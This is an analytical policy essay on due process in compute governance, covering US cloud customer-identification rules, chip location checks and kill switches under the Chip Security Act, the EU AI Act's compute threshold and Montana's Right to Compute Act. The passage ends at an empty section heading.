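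A customer could lose access in two main ways. If the provider could not verify the customer's identity, it would follow its own written procedures on whether to refuse, restrict or close the account. The Commerce Secretary could also order providers to ban a foreigner who had repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or to ban all customers in a country where many people did so. A country-wide ban would cut off innocent firms too, and they would have no accusation against them to rebut.

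Before ordering a ban, the Secretary had to consult six other senior officials and publish a summary of the reasons. The rule gives providers 180 days before a ban takes effect, although BIS's explanation of it gives 30. A ban would end after 365 days unless the Secretary published a finding that it was still necessary.

The draft gave providers better procedural rights than their customers. A provider facing a fine would get a written explanation and 30 days to object, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30. A customer who failed the identity check would get whatever "redress" the provider chose to offer. The draft also gave a banned foreigner no procedure for replying to the Secretary. But BIS based the rule on emergency powers, not on the 2018 export statute, so the exemption that protects the Entity List from ordinary judicial review would not have applied.

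The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that know-your-customer (KYC) requirements are costly, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse. It asked the government to revise or withdraw the executive order behind the identity checks, which President Trump issued in 2021, during his first term. That order stayed in force when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the revocation removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the identity-check rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

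### Two bills

Congress has considered a more direct route, the Remote Access Security Act. The 2018 export statute does not explicitly cover the use of American technology over a network, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office. The bill would extend the statute to such use. According to BillTrack50's summary of the House version, the controls would apply when a foreigner's remote access poses a serious national security risk.

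The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day. It had moved no further by June 2026. In November BIS regulated some of the same activity through its rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

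The bill would give the decision to BIS, which has to notify applicants and consider their replies. But it would also place cloud access under the 2018 statute, which exempts BIS from most judicial review. Compared with the 2024 draft, the bill might therefore give a foreign customer a better chance to make their case to officials but less chance to challenge the decision in court.

California's SB 1047 would have created a domestic version. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, broadly one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. They would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to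 shut down its work promptly.

California's SB 1047 protected privacy better than the BIS draft, because it exempted small customers and let companies supply business contacts in place of personal details. It was no better on refusals, since it required the operator to have a shutdown capability but gave the customer no right to notice or an appeal. Newsom instead objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

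### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A 2025 dispute in India showed how a private provider can cut off a customer, although it involved office software and company data, not AI chips. Nayara Energy, whose owners include the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day. On July 18 the European Union adopted new sanctions against Russia that covered Nayara, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports.

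Nayara's staff lost access to Outlook and Teams. The company said Microsoft had neither warned nor consulted it, according to Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025). It also complained that it could not access its own data, despite having fully paid for its licences. It temporarily turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for communications.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. Two days later Microsoft announced it had restored the services. Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) quotes Microsoft's statement that it was committed to its customers in India and was talking to the EU about keeping the service running.

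Nayara later said that the court had disposed of the case in its favour. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition once it had its services back. Both accounts can be true, since a court also disposes of a case when the claimant withdraws it, but neither describes a ruling on whether Microsoft had been entitled to act.

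WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara said the suspension rested solely on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified it. EU sanctions bind EU companies and business done in the EU, so it was at least debatable how far they applied to an American company's customer in India. The EU had named Nayara in its sanctions, but Microsoft made the decision to suspend service.

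Microsoft restored Nayara's access quickly, which suggests that a lawsuit can work well against a provider. But Nayara was a large employer with good lawyers, and Microsoft has a big business in India to protect. A start-up that lost its account halfway through a training run might run out of money before its first hearing.

### What happened with banks

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim write that regulators hardly enforced this requirement until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. They conclude that a cloud regulator should be willing to impose substantial penalties from the start.

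Penalties of this kind have a side effect that bank regulators call de-risking. A bank can be fined for serving a criminal but rarely for turning away an honest customer, so it may drop a whole class of customers when checking them individually costs more than they bring in.

The penalties in the BIS draft show how this could happen with compute. The maximum civil fine was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Suppose a provider earns a 30% margin and expects the maximum fine if a customer turns out to be someone it should have refused. It earns $3,000 on a $10,000 account, so the account is worth keeping only if the chance of a fine is below 1.2%. If 2% of small customers from some country are dangerous, the provider is better off refusing them all, including the harmless 98%. On accounts above $125,000, the maximum fine is twice the bill, so the break-even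 chance is 15%.

Small customers are therefore the most exposed, and a high threshold such as Egan and Heim's would protect them. Very large customers are also worth the cost of a proper investigation. Besides protecting privacy, the threshold would limit how many harmless customers a nervous provider drops.

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico and estimated that 80% of them had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. The same estimated share had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attract extra attention from regulators. Some of those customers were no doubt laundering money, so the figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes.

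*Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Charity & Security Network, 2017) found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and only about 6% had lost an account. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, 2020) found that the number of banks handling cross-border payments for other banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls on illicit finance, which suggests that they were responding partly to real risks, but their withdrawal also harms honest firms in those countries.

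### Who owes the customer an explanation

Legal writing about compute has mostly overlooked customers whom cloud providers refuse to serve. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) treats privacy as the main domestic obstacle. It discusses who should verify how companies use chips and how to keep the information secure, but not what a company can do if the verifier is wrong.

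The Constitution is of little help, because its guarantee of due process binds the government, not private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a woman in Pennsylvania complained that her electricity company had cut her off without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the、company's decision was not the state's, even though the state licensed and closely regulated the company and may have given it a monopoly.

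Eight years later, in *Blum v. Yaretsky*, the Court said that the government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it compelled or significantly encouraged that decision. If the Commerce Secretary orders a ban, the customer can therefore challenge the Secretary, and might claim the right Hesai won on appeal in August 2026 to see unclassified evidence and reply to it. If a cloud company drops the customer out of caution, there may be no official decision to challenge. The customer then has to rely on its contract, and cloud contracts usually allow the provider to suspend an account when it sees a legal or security risk.

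A statute could fill this gap, as a 2014 EU directive does for basic bank accounts. A bank must decide on a consumer's application within ten business days and give the specific reason for a refusal in writing, unless security or money-laundering rules forbid it. It must also tell the consumer how to complain to the regulator and to an outside dispute body. The directive doesn't cover firms, but lawmakers could give large compute customers the same protections, and there are far fewer of them than bank customers.

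Written reasons would be hard to combine with secret reporting. When American banks report a customer as suspicious, they are not allowed to tell the customer. If a rule for cloud providers copied this ban, a provider could not honestly explain a refusal that followed from a report, and only an outside reviewer with access to the report could correct a mistake.

Sastry and colleagues prefer that the regulator make the decision itself. This has a clear legal advantage, because the customer then faces a public body bound by the Constitution. It would also reduce de-risking if the law protected providers from penalties for serving customers the regulator had cleared. But a provider may notice a dangerous project at night, and officials may take weeks to respond. A time limit would deal with much of this problem. The provider could suspend the account at once and send the file to the regulator,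 and the suspension would end after, say, ten days unless the regulator confirmed it.

### Several clouds, one list

A customer whom Microsoft refuses can try Amazon or Google. If each provider decides for itself, any one of them can grant access, and very few harmless customers end up without it.

A harmless customer wrongly refused by one cloud provider can try another, but this doesn't help if the customer is on a government list that every provider must follow. Suppose the list wrongly includes 2% of harmless customers, and each provider independently refuses 10% of the rest. With one provider, 11.8% of harmless customers cannot get compute. With three providers the figure falls to 2.1%, and with ten it is 2.0%. Adding more providers cannot bring it below the 2% who are on the list.

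Providers' own mistakes may not be independent either. They would all use the government's high-risk profile, and Egan and Heim want them to share information so that nobody can hide a large training run by splitting it between several clouds. This is a sensible precaution, but one provider's unfounded suspicion of a customer could then lead others to refuse that customer too. The largest customers would have few alternatives if refused. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to find more than ten providers big enough to share a frontier training run.

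If cloud providers don't share a list of dangerous customers, a dangerous customer could look for the most careless provider. A shared list is therefore worth having, but it should be short, and the people on it need a way to get off it. Being able to choose among several independent providers protects everyone else.

### Scores for the design and the BIS draft

Neither scheme has come into force, so there is no practice to score.

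| Test | Researchers' design: text | BIS draft: text |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Partial | Absent |
| Contestability | Partial | Partial |
| Reviewability | Absent | Partial |
| Sunset | Absent | Partial |
| Resistance to capture | Partial | Partial |
| Pluralism of gatekeepers | Partial | Partial |

The researchers' design exempts small customers but does not get full marks for privacy because it includes checks on directors' foreign affiliations. The BIS draft fails on privacy because it would have required providers to log when individual foreigners used even the smallest accounts.

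The draft does better on expiry, since each ban would have lapsed after a year unless a new finding was published. It gets only a partial mark there because the Secretary could have renewed a ban indefinitely without a vote in Congress. Its mark for reviewability covers the Secretary's bans but not providers' own refusals.

The draft offered some protection against capture by setting out the grounds for a ban, but it also let the Secretary exempt providers from the identity checks. Membership of an industry consortium and voluntary help for law enforcement would have counted in a provider's favour, and large companies can offer both more easily than small ones. A provider that wants to keep its exemption also has a reason to refuse any customer the authorities dislike.

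## Location checks and remote shut-off in chips

Once the Malaysian university has its 800 chips, BIS has little control over them. An official can visit the building, but nobody can easily tell whether the chips will still be there next year. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026.

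Some American lawmakers therefore want a way to check where exported chips are. A connection that carries location checks could also carry an order to shut the chip down, and much of the dispute is about whether location checks will lead to remote shut-off.

### How timing shows where a chip is

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature, which identifies the chip. The server measures how long the exchange took.

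A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near. A slow reply is only weak evidence of distance, because a busy network also delays replies from nearby chips.

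Suppose the server is in Singapore and the university's chip answers in 10 milliseconds. Kuala Lumpur, Singapore and Jakarta all lie within 1,000 km, so the chip could be in any of three countries. But the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away and the mainland is farther, so the chip isn't in either place. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city, which rules out Singapore and Jakarta.

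Location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually identify the country but not the building.

The check shows which chip answered, roughly where it is, and that it is switched on, but not who is using it or what for. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. This limit is good for privacy, but location checks therefore can't detect a Chinese company renting chips abroad, a gap that BIS tried to address separately in November 2026.

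A chip's failure to respond to a location check is harder to interpret, because many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no internet connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and that in a given month 90% of the diverted chips and 2% of the others do not respond. Officials would flag 900 diverted chips and 1,980 that were where they should be, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be false.

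### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it would strengthen export controls by making it harder for China to get advanced American chips.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with longer deadlines on March 26, 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the first two versions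 and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Due within one year, but reporting is optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
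| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

If the June text becomes law this month, Commerce will have until about July 2027 to tell Congress which mechanisms it favours, until September to propose a rule and until December to finish it. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years for the assessment and another two to act on it.

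The Act wouldn't necessarily put anything on the chip. Under both 2026 versions, Commerce can choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site Commerce approved;
- periodic attestations, in which a company certifies that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by timing, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't gone to a prohibited destination.

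The requirement applies to data-centre chips exported or transferred abroad. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are products not designed or marketed for data centres.

The Secretary of Commerce makes these choices after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, who have no veto. The Commerce Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and parties. American companies and their subsidiaries can use the attestation option if they keep secure control of the chips, as can anyone else the Secretary considers reliable. An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore vouch for its own chips, while a nearby university might need an inspector or a location check unless the Secretary trusted it.

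Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman, who has no legal background but read the committee's version closely, would make the record compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty. She also wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

### Whether Congress has passed it

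As of December 4, 2026, the Act was not yet law, but it was close to being included in the final defence bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it, along with two other export bills. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Congress had not released the final text, so the June amendment is only a guide to what that text will contain.

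### An owner whose chip fails the check

Suppose the university moves 40 chips to a building with no outside connection, and they stop responding to location checks. The June text lets Commerce require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. The rule must first allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. This step would probably resolve many false alarms, although the text doesn't define how long is reasonable.

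The Act gives the university no right to be told about a report, see the evidence or appeal. It sets no penalty for a failed check alone. But BIS could refuse the university's next order or put the university on the Entity List, and the university might never learn that 40 unresponsive chips were the reason. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the March version, projects that the Act would increase the number of licences that BIS denies. It estimates that the extra work would require about ten full-time staff.

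A company that BIS accuses of violating the Act would be better protected, because the June text treats a violation as a breach of the 2018 export statute, which entitles the accused to a formal hearing before a fine. But the text also adopts that statute's provisions on administrative procedure, including the exemption from most judicial review. The university would therefore face the same obstacles in court as Changji Esquel, the textile company that could not get judges to examine the facts behind its listing.

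Location checks could also help honest buyers. Commerce must report on whether chips with security mechanisms could qualify for looser export controls. If they did, a university that can show where its chips are might find it easier to buy more, but the Act doesn't promise this.

### The missing words about due process

CSIS describes the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip's functions "without due process". That phrase isn't in the June 2026 text or in an earlier draft for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). CSIS was discussing a version with a six-month deadline and may have been paraphrasing. An owner can't rely on a procedural protection that the later texts don't contain.

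Both texts have a different clause, which in the June version bars reading the Act "to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip on command, and geofencing disables it outside a permitted area.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This is an overstatement, because a law that doesn't direct an official to do something can still leave the official free to do it. The June text lets the Secretary study any appropriate method of preventing "unauthorized use" and later require enhanced mechanisms. It also preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under the 2018 statute. A court might well infer that Congress did not want kill switches, but the bill would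 need a few different words to prohibit them outright.

Critics have some reason to worry about where the assessments might lead. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites a passage in the 2025 Senate bill that directed officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The June text is better because it omits that instruction, but the wording about unauthorised use could cover the same idea.

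### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips. The committee approved its version three weeks later, with audits and attestations among the options. Neither requires new technology on the chip, so the objection is weaker against that version, although Commerce could still require location checks.

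Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's position. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a co-sponsor, and he acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

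Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account more believable. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The tool may also work less well in an isolated laboratory than it does for connected cloud companies.

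Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The original six-month deadline was a more serious problem, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. The June text largely avoids this problem because it doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

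### From a report to a shut-off

A location check gives officials information about where a chip is, and someone still has to decide how to respond. If officials or software can disable the chip remotely, a mistake immediately deprives the owner of compute. The shut-off has little effect on privacy because the command collects no information about anyone.

In the earlier example, 1,980 chips failed the check although nobody had diverted them. If a failed check triggers only a report, those chips keep running while officials or the exporter investigate. If it triggers an automatic shut-off, the owners lose the use of their chips before anyone hears their explanation. Renting replacements for the university's 800 chips would cost about $107,500 a day at $5.60 per chip-hour, the 2024 rental price used in the earlier training-cost estimate. A ten-day appeal would cost the university more than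 $1 million even if it won, so owners would need a right to reply before the shut-off or within hours of it.

Expiry is also less useful for remote shut-off than for location reports. If a law on location reports lapses, BIS can no longer demand them. But a disabling function might remain in millions of chips after the law behind it expired, and their owners would have to trust whoever still held the keys.

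Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to go further than the Act with a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with verification before a chip could connect. If those licences needed periodic renewal, that would set an end date for the owner's permission, not for the government's power.

The power to disable installed chips would also be a tempting target for capture. In 2025 the United States suspended restrictions on Chinese firms' affiliates as part of a trade bargain. An administration that could switch off another country's data centres would have a much stronger bargaining tool, even if it never switched them off. Pettit's doorkeeper has the same kind of power, and governments seem to recognise the problem. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly out of concern about American control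 through its software.

Dividing power also matters more when chips can be shut off remotely. If one agency or company holds the key, a single mistake or theft could stop chips in many countries at once. A chip that needs several parties' signatures would reduce that risk.

By the time a report shows that a chip has reached China, BIS may be able to punish the smuggler and refuse the next order, but it can't get the chip back. A remote shut-off would deny the new owner the compute. Someone who thinks a few thousand diverted chips could contribute to a catastrophe might accept many wrongful shut-offs for that benefit. However, a failed location check rarely proves where a chip is. A server in Hong Kong could show that a chip was nearby, but more often officials would know only that the chip had not answered in time, which is poor evidence for disabling it.

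### Kill switches as a mandated vulnerability

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, has compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

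Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, argues more broadly that on-chip governance amounts to a legally mandated vulnerability. Manufacturers would have to build in, and keep working, the kind of opening for outside interference that security engineers try to remove. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would have a good reason to look for it, because every chip the mandate covered would have the same weakness.

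The usual precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency backed in the 1990s and that gave the government access to its keys. CSIS says the chip provoked a backlash abroad and that European and Asian firms sold alternatives by promising privacy.

Ball's objection is very strong against a remote shut-off. An attacker who gained control of one could stop hospitals' and power companies' computers, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns of a risk to human life where those systems have no safe way to fail. The objection is weaker against location checks. An attacker could use a stolen signing key to produce false reports, or probe the chip's connection to an outside server, but neither necessarily gives the attacker control of the chip. Audits and attestations create no new connection. Owners already trust Nvidia to supply secure firmware, so some of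 the risk exists without a mandate, although an owner can usually decide when to install an update.

### Scores for the Act

These marks apply to the June 2026 text. There is no practice to score because the Act is not yet in force.

| Test | Text | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Strong | It covers data-centre chips, whose users are nearly always organisations |
| Contestability | Partial | It allows time to repair a failed check but gives the owner no notice or right to reply |
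| Reviewability | Partial | The 2018 statute leaves only narrow claims in court |
| Sunset | Absent | The requirements have no end date |
| Resistance to capture | Partial | Commerce must explain waivers to Congress but can treat companies differently |
| Pluralism of gatekeepers | Absent | The Secretary consults other departments but decides alone |

The privacy mark would fall if Commerce used its record of chip users to identify individuals who rent time on the chips. The power to add stronger mechanisms appears to expire about seven years after enactment, since the last assessment is due in the fifth year and Commerce has two years to act on it. But any mechanism it had already required would stay in force.

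The Secretary may waive any of the Act's requirements, but two safeguards make this power harder to abuse. The Secretary must find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress must also receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. The power to vary requirements by party has no comparable safeguard, so a well-connected company could get permission to vouch for itself while a competitor had to accept inspections.

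## Two laws with a built-in right to object: the EU compute threshold and Montana's right to compute

The Chip Security Act would give a chip's owner no right to answer a failed location check. Two laws already in force do give people a right to object. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to pick out the AI models that need extra safety work, but a developer may argue that its model doesn't belong among them, and the developer has to prove it. Montana's Right to Compute Act lets people challenge state and local restrictions on computing, and puts the burden of proof on the government instead.

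### The European presumption

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. *Article 51* creates a class of models with "systemic risk", which face stricter rules. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model with those capabilities.

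Regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the EU AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4.

Developers in this class have extra duties but keep their chips. According to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), they must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce any systemic risks. They must also track serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

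### A developer just over the line

Suppose a company in Lyon plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run would need 1.02 × 10^25 operations, 2% over the threshold. On 8,000 H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, it would take about 50 days.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, points out that developers allocate compute well in advance, so the two weeks could start when the company approves its plan, before any chips are running.

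The company might try to avoid all this by cutting the training data to 16 trillion tokens, which brings the total down to 9.6 × 10^24. But the Act also counts compute spent on generating synthetic training data. If a model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, it would add 8 × 10^23 and bring the total back above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer this close to the threshold can't be sure whether it is above or below it.

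If the company notifies the Commission, it can object at the same time. The procedure, published online as the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risk. The guidelines call for evidence about the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The company could show that it is building the model mainly to translate between European languages and expects it to score far below the leading models in programming and biology.

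That argument has become easier to make. Few models had crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations when the EU agreed the Act, but a developer can now cross that threshold and still be far behind the most advanced models. If the threshold stays where it is, more and more developers will have good grounds to claim what the Act treats as an exception.

If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model stays in the stricter class. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and does not suspend the extra duties while the company waits.

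### Second looks, and models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission with a reasoned alert under *Article 90*.

This second route matters because compute is an imperfect guide to risk. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the Act's threshold doesn't count inference, the compute a model uses to answer a question. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or try many times. On Ansari's illustrative figures, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then take only 10^24. He concludes that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but are not enough on their own.

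If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months. The developer must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may still decline to reassess. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

The right to request reassessment covers only models that the Commission designated on its own initiative. The Lyon company crossed the compute threshold, so if it loses its objection, Article 52 gives it no express right to reassessment. This gap is odd because the company may have objected before training, when it had only forecasts, and would have much better evidence a few months later.

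The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers from the European Parliament and the Council of member states. Either Parliament or the Council can block the act. The Commission's powers run for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically, rather than expire, unless one of those two bodies objects.

In September 2026, Ansari still gave the threshold as 10^25. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act that year through the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's edition of the Act, current to July 27, marks no changes to Article 52.

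### Whether objections succeed

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has used the right to object. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish objections or its replies to them. If a developer objects successfully, its model doesn't appear on the list.

The best available evidence comes from another EU law, the Digital Markets Act of 2022. It also uses numerical thresholds, in this case to put extra duties on very large online platforms, and it allows objections in almost the same words. In September 2023 the Commission accepted objections for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, all of which had met the thresholds. It rejected objections from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which sued that November and lost in the EU's General Court the following July.

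The Commission sometimes accepts these objections, and a court can review a refusal within eight months. But those companies had large legal departments, and the court had agreed to fast-track ByteDance's case.

An AI developer could bring the same kind of case, and would have about two months from the Commission's decision to ask the General Court to annul it. The judges can examine the facts as well as the law, although on complex technical questions they usually intervene only if the Commission has made an obvious error. That is still far more review than a firm on the US Entity List would get, because the 2018 export statute bars most judicial review. The extra duties would still apply during the case unless the court suspended them.

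Appeals are easier to justify here than in chip licensing because mistakes do less harm either way. If the Commission wrongly rejects the Lyon company's arguments, the company pays for tests it didn't need. If the Commission wrongly accepts them, the model still has to meet the ordinary rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can designate it later, whereas a mistaken chip export can't be corrected that way.

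### Montana's test

Montana's governor signed the legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on April 16, 2025. The act requires government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". It defines these resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and networks, so it covers laptops as well as data centres.

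MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to a law, which they normally reserve for cases about fundamental rights such as free speech. Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government. Montana's Act has no separate clause on the burden, but the phrase "demonstrably necessary" also suggests that the government carries it. The Act has no clause on remedies either, so an owner has to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

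A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that operators of critical infrastructure run by AI have a risk management policy;
- dealing with fraud and deception;
- protecting people, especially minors, from someone who knowingly spreads deepfakes;
- preventing or ending nuisances from data-centre buildings.

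The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of a catastrophe.

### A state compute cap in court

Suppose a Montana agency forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the state, and a developer sues.

The agency might first argue that the Act doesn't apply, because the central clause covers restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression" and a company's largest training runs involve no such right. The legislature's findings apply the test more broadly, to "any restrictions" on private computing. A judge would have to choose between the two readings.

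If the Act applies, the agency should be able to show a compelling interest fairly easily, since few interests rank above preventing mass deaths. Showing that the cap is necessary would be much harder, because the agency would need evidence that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous in a way that smaller ones are not. The developer could reply with findings like Ansari's, and could also point out that anyone can train the same model across the border in Wyoming, so Montana's cap would prevent very little.

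The judge would then ask whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same goal. The EU, for example, requires developers of large models to test and secure them but doesn't ban the training run. A cap would be more likely to survive review if the agency let a developer show that its particular model was safe, as the EU does, because the cap would then block fewer harmless projects.

The legislature could get around the Act more easily than an agency could, because the Act is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can repeal or override with a cap on compute. A developer would then have to argue that the cap violated Montana's constitution. The Act declares that the constitution's protections for property and expression include a right to compute, but judges would decide for themselves whether they do.

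The Act also doesn't affect most of the controls in the earlier sections. It binds only state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law, which would prevail over it anyway. A Montana company therefore can't rely on the Act if BIS refuses it an export licence or a private cloud provider closes its account.

### The first disputes

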